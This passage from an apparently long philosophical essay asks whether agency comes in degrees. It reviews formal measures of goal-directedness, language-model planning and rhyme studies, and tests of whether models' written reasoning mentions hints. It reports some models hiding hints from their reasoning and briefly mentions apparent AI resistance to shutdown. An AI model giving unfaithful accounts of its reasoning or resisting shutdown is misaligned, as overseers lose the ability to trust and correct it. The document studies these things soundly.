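| Moved at random for 100 steps | 8% |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 99.9% |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough | 99.999% |

The triangle that wasted 30 steps got a higher probability than the one that went straight to its balloon. This makes sense if the probability measures confidence, because the blue balloon was hard to reach and the long path gave more evidence against a simple rule. The same ranking would be perverse if the probability measured how much agency each triangle showed.

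The answer also depends on which hypotheses the observer considers. One path headed towards the magenta balloon, then turned to the green one. The agent hypothesis fitted this path much better than the device hypothesis when Orseau and colleagues allowed for changes of goal, but the device hypothesis fitted better when they didn't.

The thermostat makes it harder to read the number as confidence. Orseau and colleagues treat it as a close call, because "keep the room near the chosen temperature" and "if the room is too cold, start heating" are about equally simple descriptions of it. Both descriptions are true, so an observer who arrives at 0.5 isn't missing a hidden fact about the thermostat. Here the number measures how much better one description is than the other. That isn't an amount of agency, though it might be a sign that the thermostat is a borderline case.

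### Whether a system would adapt

Watching a system, even for a long time, can mislead us about whether it is an agent. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe may stop the water for years. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents as systems that would change how they choose actions if those actions affected the world differently. According to them, the rock lacks any tendency to adapt, since it would be no different if the pipe were wider.

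Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, with ice on the floor. The mouse goes the way it chooses 75 per cent of the time and slips the other way 25 per cent of the time. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

If it chooses left, its chance is 0.3. If the experimenters then change the ice so that the mouse slips 75 per cent of the time, the two chances swap, and a mouse that has learned this should start choosing left to end up on the right. A mouse that does so is an agent by this test. One that keeps choosing right, however long it has had to learn, may just have a tendency to turn right.

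Suppose someone alters a thermostat's heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still switch the heater on whenever the room is too cold, so it fails the test. But if the designers had known about the change, they would probably have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process passes. Kenton and colleagues treat AI systems that learn from reward in the same way. After training, a system's policy (its rule for choosing actions) is usually fixed and fails the test. The training process passes, because training in a different environment would have produced a different policy.

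The test presumably classifies a gut bacterium the same way as the thermostat. If its runs and tumbles were swapped, it would drift away from the sugar, though natural selection might eventually produce descendants that coped. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. Dretske made a similar point about thermostats and plants, but he took it as a reason not to call them agents. Kenton and colleagues respond by widening what they test.

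Habitual behaviour can pass this test more easily than the devaluation test. In the formal version, the change is permanent and the experimenter observes the system after any learning has finished. An overtrained rat passes because it eventually stops pressing a lever that no longer works, even though it fails the devaluation test. If the rat had only one chance to respond, it would fail this test too.

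### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, wanted a number instead of a yes or no. They take up Dennett's test for having a goal, which Dung also uses, and measure how much attributing the goal helps people predict what the system does. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is:

MEG = max over π′ of E[ Σ ( log π′(D | what D depends on) − log(1/n) ) ]

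The sum covers every decision D that the system makes, and n is the number of options in that decision. E is an average over the system's actual behaviour. Each π′ is a prediction of that behaviour based only on the goal and how successfully the system pursues it. For each level of success, π′ is the most random policy that achieves that level, so the prediction assumes nothing else about the system. The formula compares this prediction with a guess that gives each option the same probability, and uses the level of success that gives the best prediction.

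With one decision and two options it becomes much simpler. If a mouse runs towards the cheese with probability p, the best prediction also gives that option a probability of p, and the score in bits is:

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| How often the mouse chooses the cheese | Score in bits |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 75% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 100% | 1 |

(MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so their own example, a mouse that chooses the cheese 80 per cent of the time, also scores 0.19. In bits that mouse scores 0.28.)

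The last ten percentage points add almost as much to the score as the forty before them. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also gets the full bit, because knowing about the cheese predicts its behaviour just as well. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could give such a mouse a negative score, but they keep the unsigned version for simplicity.

MEG comes closer to measuring a degree of agency than the probability of being an agent does. Watching the mouse for longer gives a more accurate estimate of its score but doesn't push the score towards the maximum. Even so, MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a purely random one, and the maximum amount of evidence grows with the size of the problem. The maximum is log₂ n bits for a decision between n options, summed over all decisions. It is 1 bit for a choice between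 two options, 3 bits for a choice between eight, and 10 bits for ten successive choices between two.

Raw scores therefore can't be compared across systems that face different problems. A system that picks the best of 16 options only half the time, and spreads its mistakes evenly, scores 1.05 bits, slightly more than the 1 bit scored by a mouse that always finds the cheese. Dividing each score by its maximum reverses the order, giving the system 0.26 and the mouse 1. But it also gives a perfect choice between two options the same score as a perfect choice between a thousand, which is not obviously right either.

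The score also depends on how easy the goal is. MacDermott and colleagues simulated a system that crosses a small grid beside a cliff, and varied the length of the target region from one to four squares. The system always followed the best available policy, but its score for reaching the target fell as the target grew, because success became weaker evidence that it was aiming there.

A system can have a goal and still score zero. Someone who searches the whole house for keys they left at work scores zero for finding them, since nothing they do in the house affects whether they find them. Any system that always responds to the same situation in the same way gets the maximum score if its "goal" can be to perform exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by defining goals in terms of outcomes, and note that we would learn little from scoring a language model on its own text.

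*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) draws the more drastic conclusion that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that piece, any cheese at all, or an end to its hunger, and each is a different goal to put into the formula. If two mice compete for the same piece and each has to consider what the other will do, the calculation soon becomes impractical. Rajcic and Søgaard think a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

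The objection about competing mice is a serious practical problem, but the one about describing goals is weaker than it looks. An experimenter can feed the mouse first or swap the cheese for peanuts, and hypotheses about its goal that fitted its earlier behaviour equally well will then predict different behaviour. The results may never single out one exact goal, but they can still show that the mouse is trying to get food.

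### Choosing a frame of reference

If every measurement depends on choices like these, perhaps agency does too. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that one can measure a system's agency only relative to a frame of reference. They start from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's conditions for agency, which they divide into four, and argue that each requires a choice:

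1. Where the system ends and its surroundings begin. A person who uses a stick to feel their way can count as ending at the hand or at the tip of the stick.
2. Which variables to use in working out whether the system is the source of its actions.
3. What counts as really pursuing a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C behaves as if it wanted the room to be at 20°C.
4. Which changes in behaviour count as adapting. A program that always gives the same answer to the same question adapts to the question, but one could also say that it never changes.

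Kenton and colleagues accept the second of these for their own test, and one of their examples illustrates it. Some learning systems consist of an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward each action would bring. A detailed model of such a system contains two agents with different goals, while a coarser model contains only one. Kenton and colleagues regard both models as accurate.

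A property can depend on a frame of reference and still be objective. A passenger on a train is stationary relative to the seat and moving relative to the track, and both are facts regardless of what anybody thinks. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) are therefore too quick to object, in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, that frame-dependence would make agency a property of the observer's perspective and not of the system.

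A stronger reply is that some frames are better than others. Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument, not a proof, and leave open how to choose a frame. They call the choices arbitrary, but several boundaries can be possible without being equally good. A bacterium marks itself off from its surroundings, as Barandiaran and colleagues require of an agent, so its membrane is a much better boundary than a line drawn through the middle of the cell. Nothing comparable settles whether a thermostat includes the wiring, so frame-dependence is probably a bigger problem for artefacts than for organisms.

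It also has little bearing on whether agency comes in degrees, because yes-or-no properties (such as being stationary) and quantities (such as speed) can both depend on the frame of reference.

### What the system does with information

Kagan and colleagues also argue that behaviour alone can't establish agency, since very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. They propose to look at how a system processes information, and distinguish three classes:

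- Class I systems respond to their present input and have no memory. Simple reflexes are an example.
- Class II systems have a memory, so that past inputs affect their responses, but the way they combine inputs never changes.
- Class III systems change the way they process inputs as a result of their own earlier activity.

They argue that a system must belong to Class III to be an agent, but that belonging to Class III isn't enough. The proposal is therefore only a partial threshold, since it could rule out some systems but couldn't establish that any system is an agent.

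The boundaries between the classes are less objective than Kagan and colleagues hope. They put classical on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although engineers often use the two names for the same thing. The distinction may make sense for a thermostat that starts heating at 19°C and stops at 21°C. At 20°C, its behaviour depends on whether the heating is already on. The thermostat has a memory if the switch that records this is part of it, but merely receives another input if the switch belongs to the heater. So the class depends on where one draws the thermostat's boundary, as Abel and colleagues would predict.

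The line between Class II and Class III has a similar problem. Learning changes a program's internal settings, which seems to put it in Class III. But one can also describe the settings as part of its memory and the learning procedure as a fixed rule for updating them, which would put it in Class II. Kagan and colleagues need a reason to prefer the first description. There may well be one, but it can't come from the program's information processing, which is the same under both descriptions.

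### Wholes and parts

The choice of boundary matters most when one possible agent contains others. The 2025 report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives the example of termites.

It might be unreasonable to attribute the goal of building a mound to a single termite, but attributing it to the colony could predict the colony's behaviour very well.

With MEG, such comparisons need care because the formula adds up decisions. Suppose each of 1,000 termites chooses between two places to drop a pellet of mud, and picks the more useful place 53 per cent of the time. Each choice scores 0.0026 bits, so the colony's thousand choices score 2.6 bits, well over twice as much as the mouse that never misses the cheese. Yet the termites in this example need take no account of one another, so the high total is no reason to think that the colony is itself an agent.

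One remedy is to measure the whole relative to its parts. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) cites methods that compare a description of the parts with a description of the whole, and argues that any notion of goal-directedness has to consider what a possible agent would have done in other circumstances. An experimenter could test a termite colony by damaging its mound in various ways. If the colony's goal predicts the repairs better than the habits of individual termites do, that is some reason to treat the colony as an agent, but if the habits predict the repairs equally well, the goal may be only a convenient summary.

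The causal test has its own difficulty with groups. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure mistakenly merges a person and a robot into a single agent when the two share a goal.

### Scoring language models

A low score for reaching a goal can mean that a system isn't trying or that it isn't able. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by measuring how fully a model uses the abilities it has:

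goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

Suppose stacking two blocks at random gives a 15 cm tower on average, and a model whose abilities would allow 18 cm builds a tower of 17 cm. The model scores 2/3. A less able model that could manage only 17 cm would score 1 for the same tower.

The models worked in a simulated world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. They could measure a block as often as they liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10 per cent, so a careful model would measure several times and take an average. There were four tasks:

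- Information gathering: measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower from two of them.
- Cognitive effort: given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers that are as equal as possible.
- Plan and execute: do the same and then build the towers, although one action in five goes wrong at random and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes appear.
- Combined: do all of this without being told the heights.

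Everitt and colleagues also tested each model on the parts of these tasks separately, such as estimating the height of one block, and used the results to calculate how well it could have done on the full tasks. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks.

Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score. Models did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that their answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement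 they remained well short of a full score.

Two findings suggest that the scores measure something real. First, the models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and mostly also in a separate test of whether they would rebuild a tower that kept falling down. Second, this order differed from their order of ability. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building towers when that was its only task, but no better than the others when building was part of a larger task.

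The scores measure something closer to effort on an assigned task than to agency. An employee who rushes through a dull form to get home for a birthday party would score badly at filling in forms, but would be no less an agent. Everitt and colleagues recognise that the models may have had competing goals from their training, such as keeping answers short. They also assume that a small task needs less goal-directedness than a large one, and they tested the models in only one simulated world. The models are now several generations old, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

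In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied both the behaviour and the internal representations of GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, as it navigated towards a goal square on grids with walls. The model chose a best possible move 97 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 79 per cent on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task and not to incidental features of the layout.

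When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When there was no door and the key was useless, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. This behaviour shows that the goal in the model's instructions wasn't the only influence on it, but not that it lacked a goal, since a person who has played a lot of video games might do the same.

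Arghal and colleagues then trained a separate program to reconstruct the model's picture of the grid from its internal activity. The reconstructions were about 75 per cent accurate and usually placed the goal near its true position. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. If the reconstructions are faithful, many of the model's mistakes came from a poor picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal, a distinction that behaviour alone can't reveal.

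The evidence for that is only suggestive. The model's moves usually fitted the real grid slightly better than the reconstructed one, perhaps because the reconstruction had to show a single square even where the model's internal picture was imprecise. Arghal and colleagues also changed the activity in one layer at the places where they had read it, but the model's moves didn't change, so they haven't established that the model was using the picture they found.

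### Whether a continuous score supports gradualism

Being able to score agency on a continuous scale does not show that agency comes in degrees, because the formula usually determines whether the result is a score or a yes or no. Kenton and colleagues designed their test to give a yes or no. The same idea could be turned into a score by counting how many kinds of change a system would adapt to, without any change in the mice or thermostats themselves. Orseau and colleagues' probability is continuous even though it compares only two categories.

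Some formulas also give scores to things that nobody considers agents. *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) defines a quantity called bi-predictability, which measures how well the present situation S and an action A predict the outcome S′:

P = MI(S, A; S′) / (H(S) + H(A) + H(S′))

H is the uncertainty of each variable in bits, and MI is how much knowing S and A reduces the uncertainty about S′. Suppose a stone is equally likely to be on either of two shelves, and stays where it is. It takes no action, so H(A) is 0, and knowing its present position removes the one bit of uncertainty about its later position. P is 1/2. If a robot instead moves the stone to a shelf picked at random, regardless of where the stone was before, the action completely determines the outcome, but P is only 1/3 because the action adds a bit of uncertainty to the total. The paper's mathematics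 separates out the action's own contribution, which is 1 bit for the robot and 0 for the stone left alone. P as a whole measures predictability, so a gradualist who treated it as an amount of agency would have to rank the undisturbed stone above the robot.

*A Matter of Time* (2026) replaces the single scale with an ordering of four conditions: autonomy, goal-directedness, agency and open-endedness. It presents this as an alternative to treating agency as all or nothing. But agency is one of the four conditions, so a threshold theorist could accept the ordering and say that something is an agent only if it meets that condition.

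A continuous scale can reveal a threshold. Density, for example, is measured on a continuous scale, and the density of cooling water drops suddenly when the water freezes.

Measurements of agency could provide evidence in the same way. Researchers would need to give the same task to many systems, from a thermostat to a person, so that all had the same maximum score. If the scores spread out evenly, and other abilities such as planning and learning improved steadily with them, that would support gradualism. If the scores fell into two groups with a wide gap between them, and several abilities appeared together in the higher-scoring group, that would support a threshold. Everitt and colleagues compared eight language models, and Arghal and colleagues studied one. Neither experiment included a thermostat, an animal or a person, so neither could have found such a gap.

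## AI systems that neither react by reflex nor deliberate

Until somebody runs such an experiment, the best way to compare a thermostat with a language model is to look at how each works. A thermostat only turns on the heating when the room is colder than the set temperature, but how a language model works takes longer to describe.

### From predicting words to carrying out tasks

Given some text, a language model calculates how probable each possible next word is. In an example from *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024), a model gives "an animal" a 90 per cent chance of following "A cat is", and "cute" a 10 per cent chance. A program picks one of the likely words, adds it to the text and runs the model on the longer text, repeating these steps until the reply is finished.

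The probabilities come from training, which adjusts billions of settings inside the model so that it better predicts what people wrote. Developers then usually train the model further on people's judgements of its answers, because the most likely continuation of a question isn't always a helpful answer.

So far this produces only text. To make an AI agent, developers add a program that treats some of the text as commands. Coscientist, a chemistry system from 2023, worked like this:

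1. Its instructions listed commands for searching the web, reading manuals, running code and operating laboratory equipment.
2. A user asked it to carry out a Suzuki reaction, a common way of linking carbon atoms, with the chemicals available.
3. The model produced a line that began with the word GOOGLE and continued with a search query about the reaction.
4. The program ran the search and added the results to the text.
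5. The model continued from the longer text, for example by writing code to calculate the quantities, and the loop went on until the task was complete.

In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) describes current AI agents as refinements of the same loop, with more tools, longer texts to work from and richer memory. They can also work for much longer. Ferreira mentions a test of 108 computer tasks, which take people a median of about 1.6 hours.

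### Why "reflex" and "deliberation" both fit badly

A language model's responses differ from a reflex such as blinking at a puff of air, which is unlearned and doesn't depend on what the person was talking about. The model learns its responses in training, and its response to "Yes, go ahead" depends on everything earlier in the text. Its responses can also serve ends many steps away. Coscientist, for example, searched the web for information to use in an experiment it hadn't yet designed.

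Each step a language model takes may be like a reflex, since the model just calculates probabilities from the preceding text. But it adds each new word to that text, which therefore works as a memory, and a description of one step leaves out nearly everything of interest about a task that takes hours.

Deliberation is harder to rule out. The man who chose between two roads considered both and took the longer one because of what he had considered. To do something similar, a model would have to look ahead, compare options, and choose its next action because of that comparison. Researchers have looked for signs of planning in models' internal activity and checked whether models' written reasoning mentions what changed their answers.

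### Looking ahead to a rhyme

Rhyming couplets are a convenient test of planning because the first line restricts how the second can end. In an example from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the first line describes a man who sees a carrot and has to "grab it", and Claude ends the second with "rabbit". The researchers first guessed that Claude wrote such lines word by word, without much forethought.

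*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes the second line of a rhyming couplet. The researchers broke the model's internal activity down into features, many of which correspond to a word or an idea. Features for possible rhyme words were already active at the line break, before the model had produced any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed these features and activated others, the line ended differently. The same change at other points in the text had no effect, so the model seems to have settled on its rhyme at the line break.

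Later work suggests that language models can plan ahead, but only to a limited extent. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count something as planning only if an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word and also shapes the words leading up to it. They studied Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In models that could plan, a representation of a word such as "accountant" made the model write "an" before it instead of "a". Larger models planned better. When writing couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

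A model can also contain information about a rhyme without using it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui studied three families of models at more than ten sizes. In all three families, they could read information about the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break, and more clearly in larger models. But when they altered that activity, they found that only one model, Gemma-3-27B, depended on it. In *What's the plan?* (2026), by contrast, researchers could change the rhyme across models by steering, or pushing the internal activity in a chosen direction. The two results are compatible because steering shows that a model can use such information, while Ma and Rui's method tests whether it normally does.

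Information about rhymes increased steadily with model size, but only one model was found to depend on it. A threshold could produce this pattern, though one model is very little evidence. Finding a rhyme in advance is more like the way a person's hand opens to the right width on its way to a cup than like deliberation. Several candidate words may be active at the line break, but none of these experiments shows a model weighing the reasons for one against the reasons for another.

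### Reasoning that leaves out the reason

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks much more like deliberation. Researchers test whether this reasoning shows why a model gave its answer by asking it a multiple-choice question twice, once with a hint at one of the options. If the model switches to that option, the hint presumably made the difference, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of such cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39 per cent.

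The missing hints are also indirect evidence of planning. *What's the plan?* points out that a model that justifies a suggested answer must have been considering that answer before it wrote the justification.

Newer models remain easy to influence. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports how often hints changed the answers of 12 reasoning models. The average rate ranged from 20.2 per cent for MiniMax-M2.5 to 44.6 per cent for Qwen3.5-27B. Of the six kinds of hint, rearranging the options had the smallest effect.

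*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced a model's answer. The models mentioned the hint in their reasoning in about 88 per cent of these cases, but in their final answer in only about 33 per cent. In more than half of the cases, the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer.

The 88 per cent looks far better than the 2025 figures, but it comes from different models and a lenient count. The count includes any reasoning that contains keywords from the hint, even if it repeats the hint with no statement that the answer relied on it. This is not enough evidence to conclude that written reasoning has become a reliable record of why models answer as they do.

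An unmentioned hint matters to Davidson's account in particular, because he thought the reason for which someone acts must be a cause of the action. If a model's answer came from the hint, the considerations in its written reasoning weren't the whole cause, and may not have been a cause at all. People also give reasons that don't explain what they did, like the patients who put on a second pair of glasses and say it seemed natural. A model can often answer a multiple-choice question without writing anything down first, but in a long calculation it has to read back its earlier results, so there the written reasoning probably helps cause the answer. The hint tests show that written reasoning is incomplete, but they fall well short of showing that it has no effect on the answer.

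### Five systems and four tests

The table uses this evidence to try out the thresholds philosophers have proposed for agency. Davidson's intention test requires that a system do something intentionally. Barandiaran and colleagues' self-maintenance test requires that its norms come from keeping itself going, and Dretske's learning test requires that its inner states got their functions from its own history. The last column gives a rough profile on Dung's five scales. The bottom three rows all involve the same language model.

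| System | Intention | Self-maintenance | Learning | Profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat that follows a rule | No | No | No | At most a minimal goal; no planning |
| Game player still learning from reward | Only in a thin sense | Disputed, probably no | Yes | Clear goal and some planning; acts only inside the game |
| Language model giving one reply | Disputed, probably no | Disputed, probably no | Disputed | A little planning; starts nothing by itself and needs a reader to have any effect |
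| Same model on a long task with tools | Disputed | Disputed, probably no | Disputed | Clear goal, long plans and large effects; starts when told |
| Same again, with written reasoning | Disputed | Disputed, probably no | Disputed | As above, with more planning and perhaps some reflection |

The game player's "thin sense" is Butlin's, and it applies only if the game player looks ahead.

At a May 2026 symposium summarised in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026), the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi argued that language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions and only reproduce statistical patterns in language. Her account describes how the models learned, but it doesn't settle what they learned. Claude's rhyme features came from training on text, and they control what the model writes several words later, which is one of the things intentions do.

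Davidson's argument that animals lack beliefs because they lack language is also hard to apply here, since language models use language. He also requires a believer to understand that beliefs can be false. An AI agent that repairs a program and then runs a test to see whether the repair worked at least behaves as though it might be wrong.

Answers to Anscombe's question "Why?" are better supported for a long task than for a single reply. A model asked why it put a particular word in the middle of a line of verse will produce an explanation, but it writes that explanation afterwards, and the hint tests give good reason to distrust it. When an AI agent is asked why it is running a test, the answer "To see whether the repair worked" fits what it has done so far and predicts what it will do if the test fails. This evidence of intention is about as good as the evidence that a slinking cat is stalking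 a bird. Written reasoning adds a plan that observers can read in advance and compare with what happens, though it strengthens the case only as far as the plan guides the behaviour. The remaining dispute about the long task is mostly over whether an intention needs something more, such as a mind that understands what it intends.

Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, would change every verdict in the self-maintenance column to "Yes". He argues that all AI systems meet Barandiaran and colleagues' three conditions because they are distinguishable from their surroundings, use computing resources to affect those surroundings, and pursue a goal that someone programmed into them. But the third condition, as Longin himself describes it, requires norms that the system generates, and a programmed goal isn't one. By his reasoning, the thermostat would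 also qualify.

Barandiaran told the 2026 symposium that current AI is better understood as intelligence without agency. Clémence Bergerot, who works on reinforcement learning, found rudimentary versions of all three conditions in systems that learn from reward, but she agreed there that designers specify the systems' goals. Some participants thought that apparent resistance to being shut down might indicate emerging agency. Whether it does depends on why the system resists. An AI agent might keep itself running to finish a job, whereas finding food matters for a bacterium because it has to stay alive.

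The learning column is in dispute because it is unclear which individual did the learning. Training gave the language model's inner states their functions, but a user deals with one running copy, which had all those states from the moment it started, much as a bacterium has its receptors from birth. Most of what this copy does comes from training it never went through. What it learns during the task is its own, but that may be no more than a few pages of text. The game player in the table avoids this problem only because it is still learning, and a copy that had stopped learning would have the same problem.

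### Whose goals they are

Another argument against calling these systems agents starts from where their goals come from. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, think that a bacterium has basic agency and that ChatGPT doesn't. They don't require consciousness for basic agency, and they leave room for future AI systems to have it. Their argument about current ones goes roughly like this:

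1. An agent responds to its surroundings, acts without constant direction and changes its behaviour through experience, in pursuit of aims of its own.
2. AI systems pursue objectives that people set in advance.
3. They don't learn from what happens to them, and only react to prompts.
4. They have no body that engages with an environment.
5. So they only appear to be agents.

The second premise fits a chess program better than the AI agents of late 2026. Developers choose what training rewards and a user supplies the task, but the system then works out intermediate goals that neither specified, such as learning how a piece of laboratory equipment works. Formosa and colleagues also describe AI systems as bound by the directives in their programming and training data. OpenAI said in October 2026 that it could not fully explain why some of its agents had read more into routine instructions than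 was there. Surprising behaviour isn't necessarily a system's own, but it is poorly described as "set in advance".

Defenders of the argument can reply that the intermediate goals all derive from the assigned one. Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre said much the same at the 2026 symposium, where he contrasted agents' own ends with the externally assigned goals of AI systems. But natural selection gave the bacterium its goal, and the bacterium can't take up a new one on request. If rigid objectives rule out agency, the bacterium has a weaker claim to it than an AI agent. The bacterium does have a stake in the outcome, because it dies if it fails. So the premise about objectives depends on self-maintenance, and it would be clearer to argue for that directly. Jeff Sebo warned the same audience against holding AI to stricter standards than people, whose goals also come from their biology and upbringing.

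The same conclusion applies to the premise about bodies. Coscientist operated real laboratory equipment, and an AI agent that edits files responds to their contents. It would be odd to say that such systems don't engage with anything, though they lack a body that they have to keep alive.

Formosa and colleagues have a better case when they discuss full autonomy, which they think requires people to reflect on their values and revise them. They compare AI systems to people who grew up under oppression, because training imposes values that the systems can't critically revise. Even if they are right about autonomy, little follows about agency, since cats are agents and don't revise their values either.

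### Experience after training

The premise about learning was already doubtful in 2025. A language model's weights usually stay fixed after training, but an AI agent that tries a different repair after a test fails has changed its behaviour in response to the failure. Whether that is enough depends on how much an agent must retain from past events, a question van Lier and Muñoz-Gil address.

Theirs is a threshold view. They reject the suggestion that philosophers should study AI in terms of degrees of agency, because they see a categorical difference between having some agent-like qualities and being an agent. On their model, an agent is a system that things can be up to. It can be up to a cat whether it scratches the couch, for example, but not whether it sheds hair. What is up to an agent depends on three factors:

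- its accessible history, meaning what this individual has learned and achieved;
- its adaptive repertoire, meaning the ways it can act, to which it can add;
- its environment.

The agent's actions in turn change these factors, and in the process the agent can form goals that nobody gave it. It needn't be alive or conscious.

Coscientist failed this test because it had a fixed set of four tools and its memory was reset after each experiment. Characters in Smallville, a simulated village, did better. ChatGPT controlled them, and each had a growing record of what had happened to it. The researchers prompted one character to organise a Valentine's party. She invited nine others, three of them passed the invitation on, and those who accepted changed their plans for the day. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think there is a case for calling these characters genuine agents, though only inside the simulation.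 They suggest that a system might be an agent without qualification if it had Coscientist's access to the real world, a history like the characters' and the ability to acquire new tools.

By late 2026 the missing parts are available. Ferreira describes chat assistants with memory of earlier conversations and coding agents with memory files, and mentions Voyager, an earlier system that built its own library of skills. Some current systems therefore probably meet van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's conditions, as they expected would happen fairly soon. The objection that AI systems only react to prompts has held up better, since Ferreira says that most of them still start work because of a request, a schedule or some other outside event. But needing an outside trigger doesn't rule out agency, since a plumber who only goes out when called is still acting when he mends the pipe.

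The model provides less of a threshold than it seems to. A history can consist of one note or ten years' experience, and a repertoire can grow by one tool or a thousand, so someone has to decide how much is enough. The reason for insisting on a categorical difference is also weak. van Lier and Muñoz-Gil say that people trust agents and merely rely on machines, so calling a language model an agent would probably lead people to give it responsibilities. But their model also counts cats as agents, and people don't give cats responsibilities, so something besides agency must justify the trust.

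### Ordered kinds, and a floor with grades above it

Longin calls his view gradual, but he describes a series of distinct kinds of agency. He thinks every AI system satisfies the broad notion at the bottom of the series. He thinks none satisfies Davidson's narrow notion at the top, because any meaning in an AI system's states comes from human developers. He wants further kinds in between, so that philosophers can distinguish a humanoid robot from diagnostic software.

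He excluded AI from the top kind because he thought developers put the meaning into these systems by hand, which is no longer plausible. Claude's "rabbit" feature, for example, developed in training, and researchers had to search for it. One can still doubt that the feature means anything to Claude.

For systems between reflex and deliberation, Longin proposes a minimal theory of mind, which psychologists developed to explain how young children and apes follow what others are doing. A system with this ability can tell what a movement is aimed at and register where it last encountered an object. It then acts as if the object were still there, even if someone has moved it. In 2020 he thought a system would need a special design for this. An AI agent now does something similar without a special design when it works out what a vague request is for, or looks for a file where it last found it.

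The ability to understand what others are trying to do seems to be the wrong one to require for agency, because a system can have it without doing much itself. A shop camera that predicted which customers were heading for the whisky would have much of this ability. A robot exploring an empty planet would have no use for it, but might still pursue a goal for several years.

Ferreira combines a threshold with degrees more explicitly, in a theoretical paper without experiments. To be an agent, a system must have five things at least in part: lasting intentions, perception of its situation, a way of weighing how much something matters, a choice of behaviour within limits, and revision in light of results. This minimum is "a floor, not a score". Above it, agency varies with how fully the system has these five and four others, such as deciding whether and when to act. Each of the nine counts as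 absent, partial or full, and the average gives a percentage:

| System | Average over the nine | Meets the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 22% | No |
| Chatbot without memory | 33% | No |
| Chat assistant with memory and tools | 39% | Yes |
| Game player that trains against itself | 50% | Yes |
| Coding agent with tools | 56% | Yes |

Ferreira's percentage doesn't determine whether a system is an agent. Ferreira also gives 61 per cent to a line of research on when software should interrupt its user. A system built only on that research would rank above the coding agent but still not be an agent, because it would have no limits on what it could choose.

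This position is consistent, and like Dung's it treats "agent" as a word that works like "bent". Its weak point is the distinction between the chatbot and the chat assistant, which differ in one respect, worth half a point out of nine. The chatbot's evaluations depend only on the current conversation, while the assistant's also depend on its memory and the expected consequences of its actions. Ferreira adds that merely retrieving notes into the conversation isn't enough. But a language model's memory often works that way, with a program finding relevant notes and adding them to the text. In that case, the model in the assistant does the same thing as the model in the chatbot, but with more text as input. The assistant can still be an agent when the chatbot isn't, but only if the program and the notes are part of the assistant.

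### What is doing the acting

A firm might leave an AI agent to tidy its customer records overnight. If the agent finds that someone has locked the database, the manager will want to know what it will do next.

The intention test helps her only if the agent passes. She could then expect its stated plan to be a fair guide to its behaviour, apart from the gaps that the hint tests reveal. If it failed, it would be in the same group as the thermostat, and she would learn nothing about the lock. If the agent fails the self-maintenance test, she can infer that it has no survival of its own to protect, but it may still go to some lengths to finish the job.

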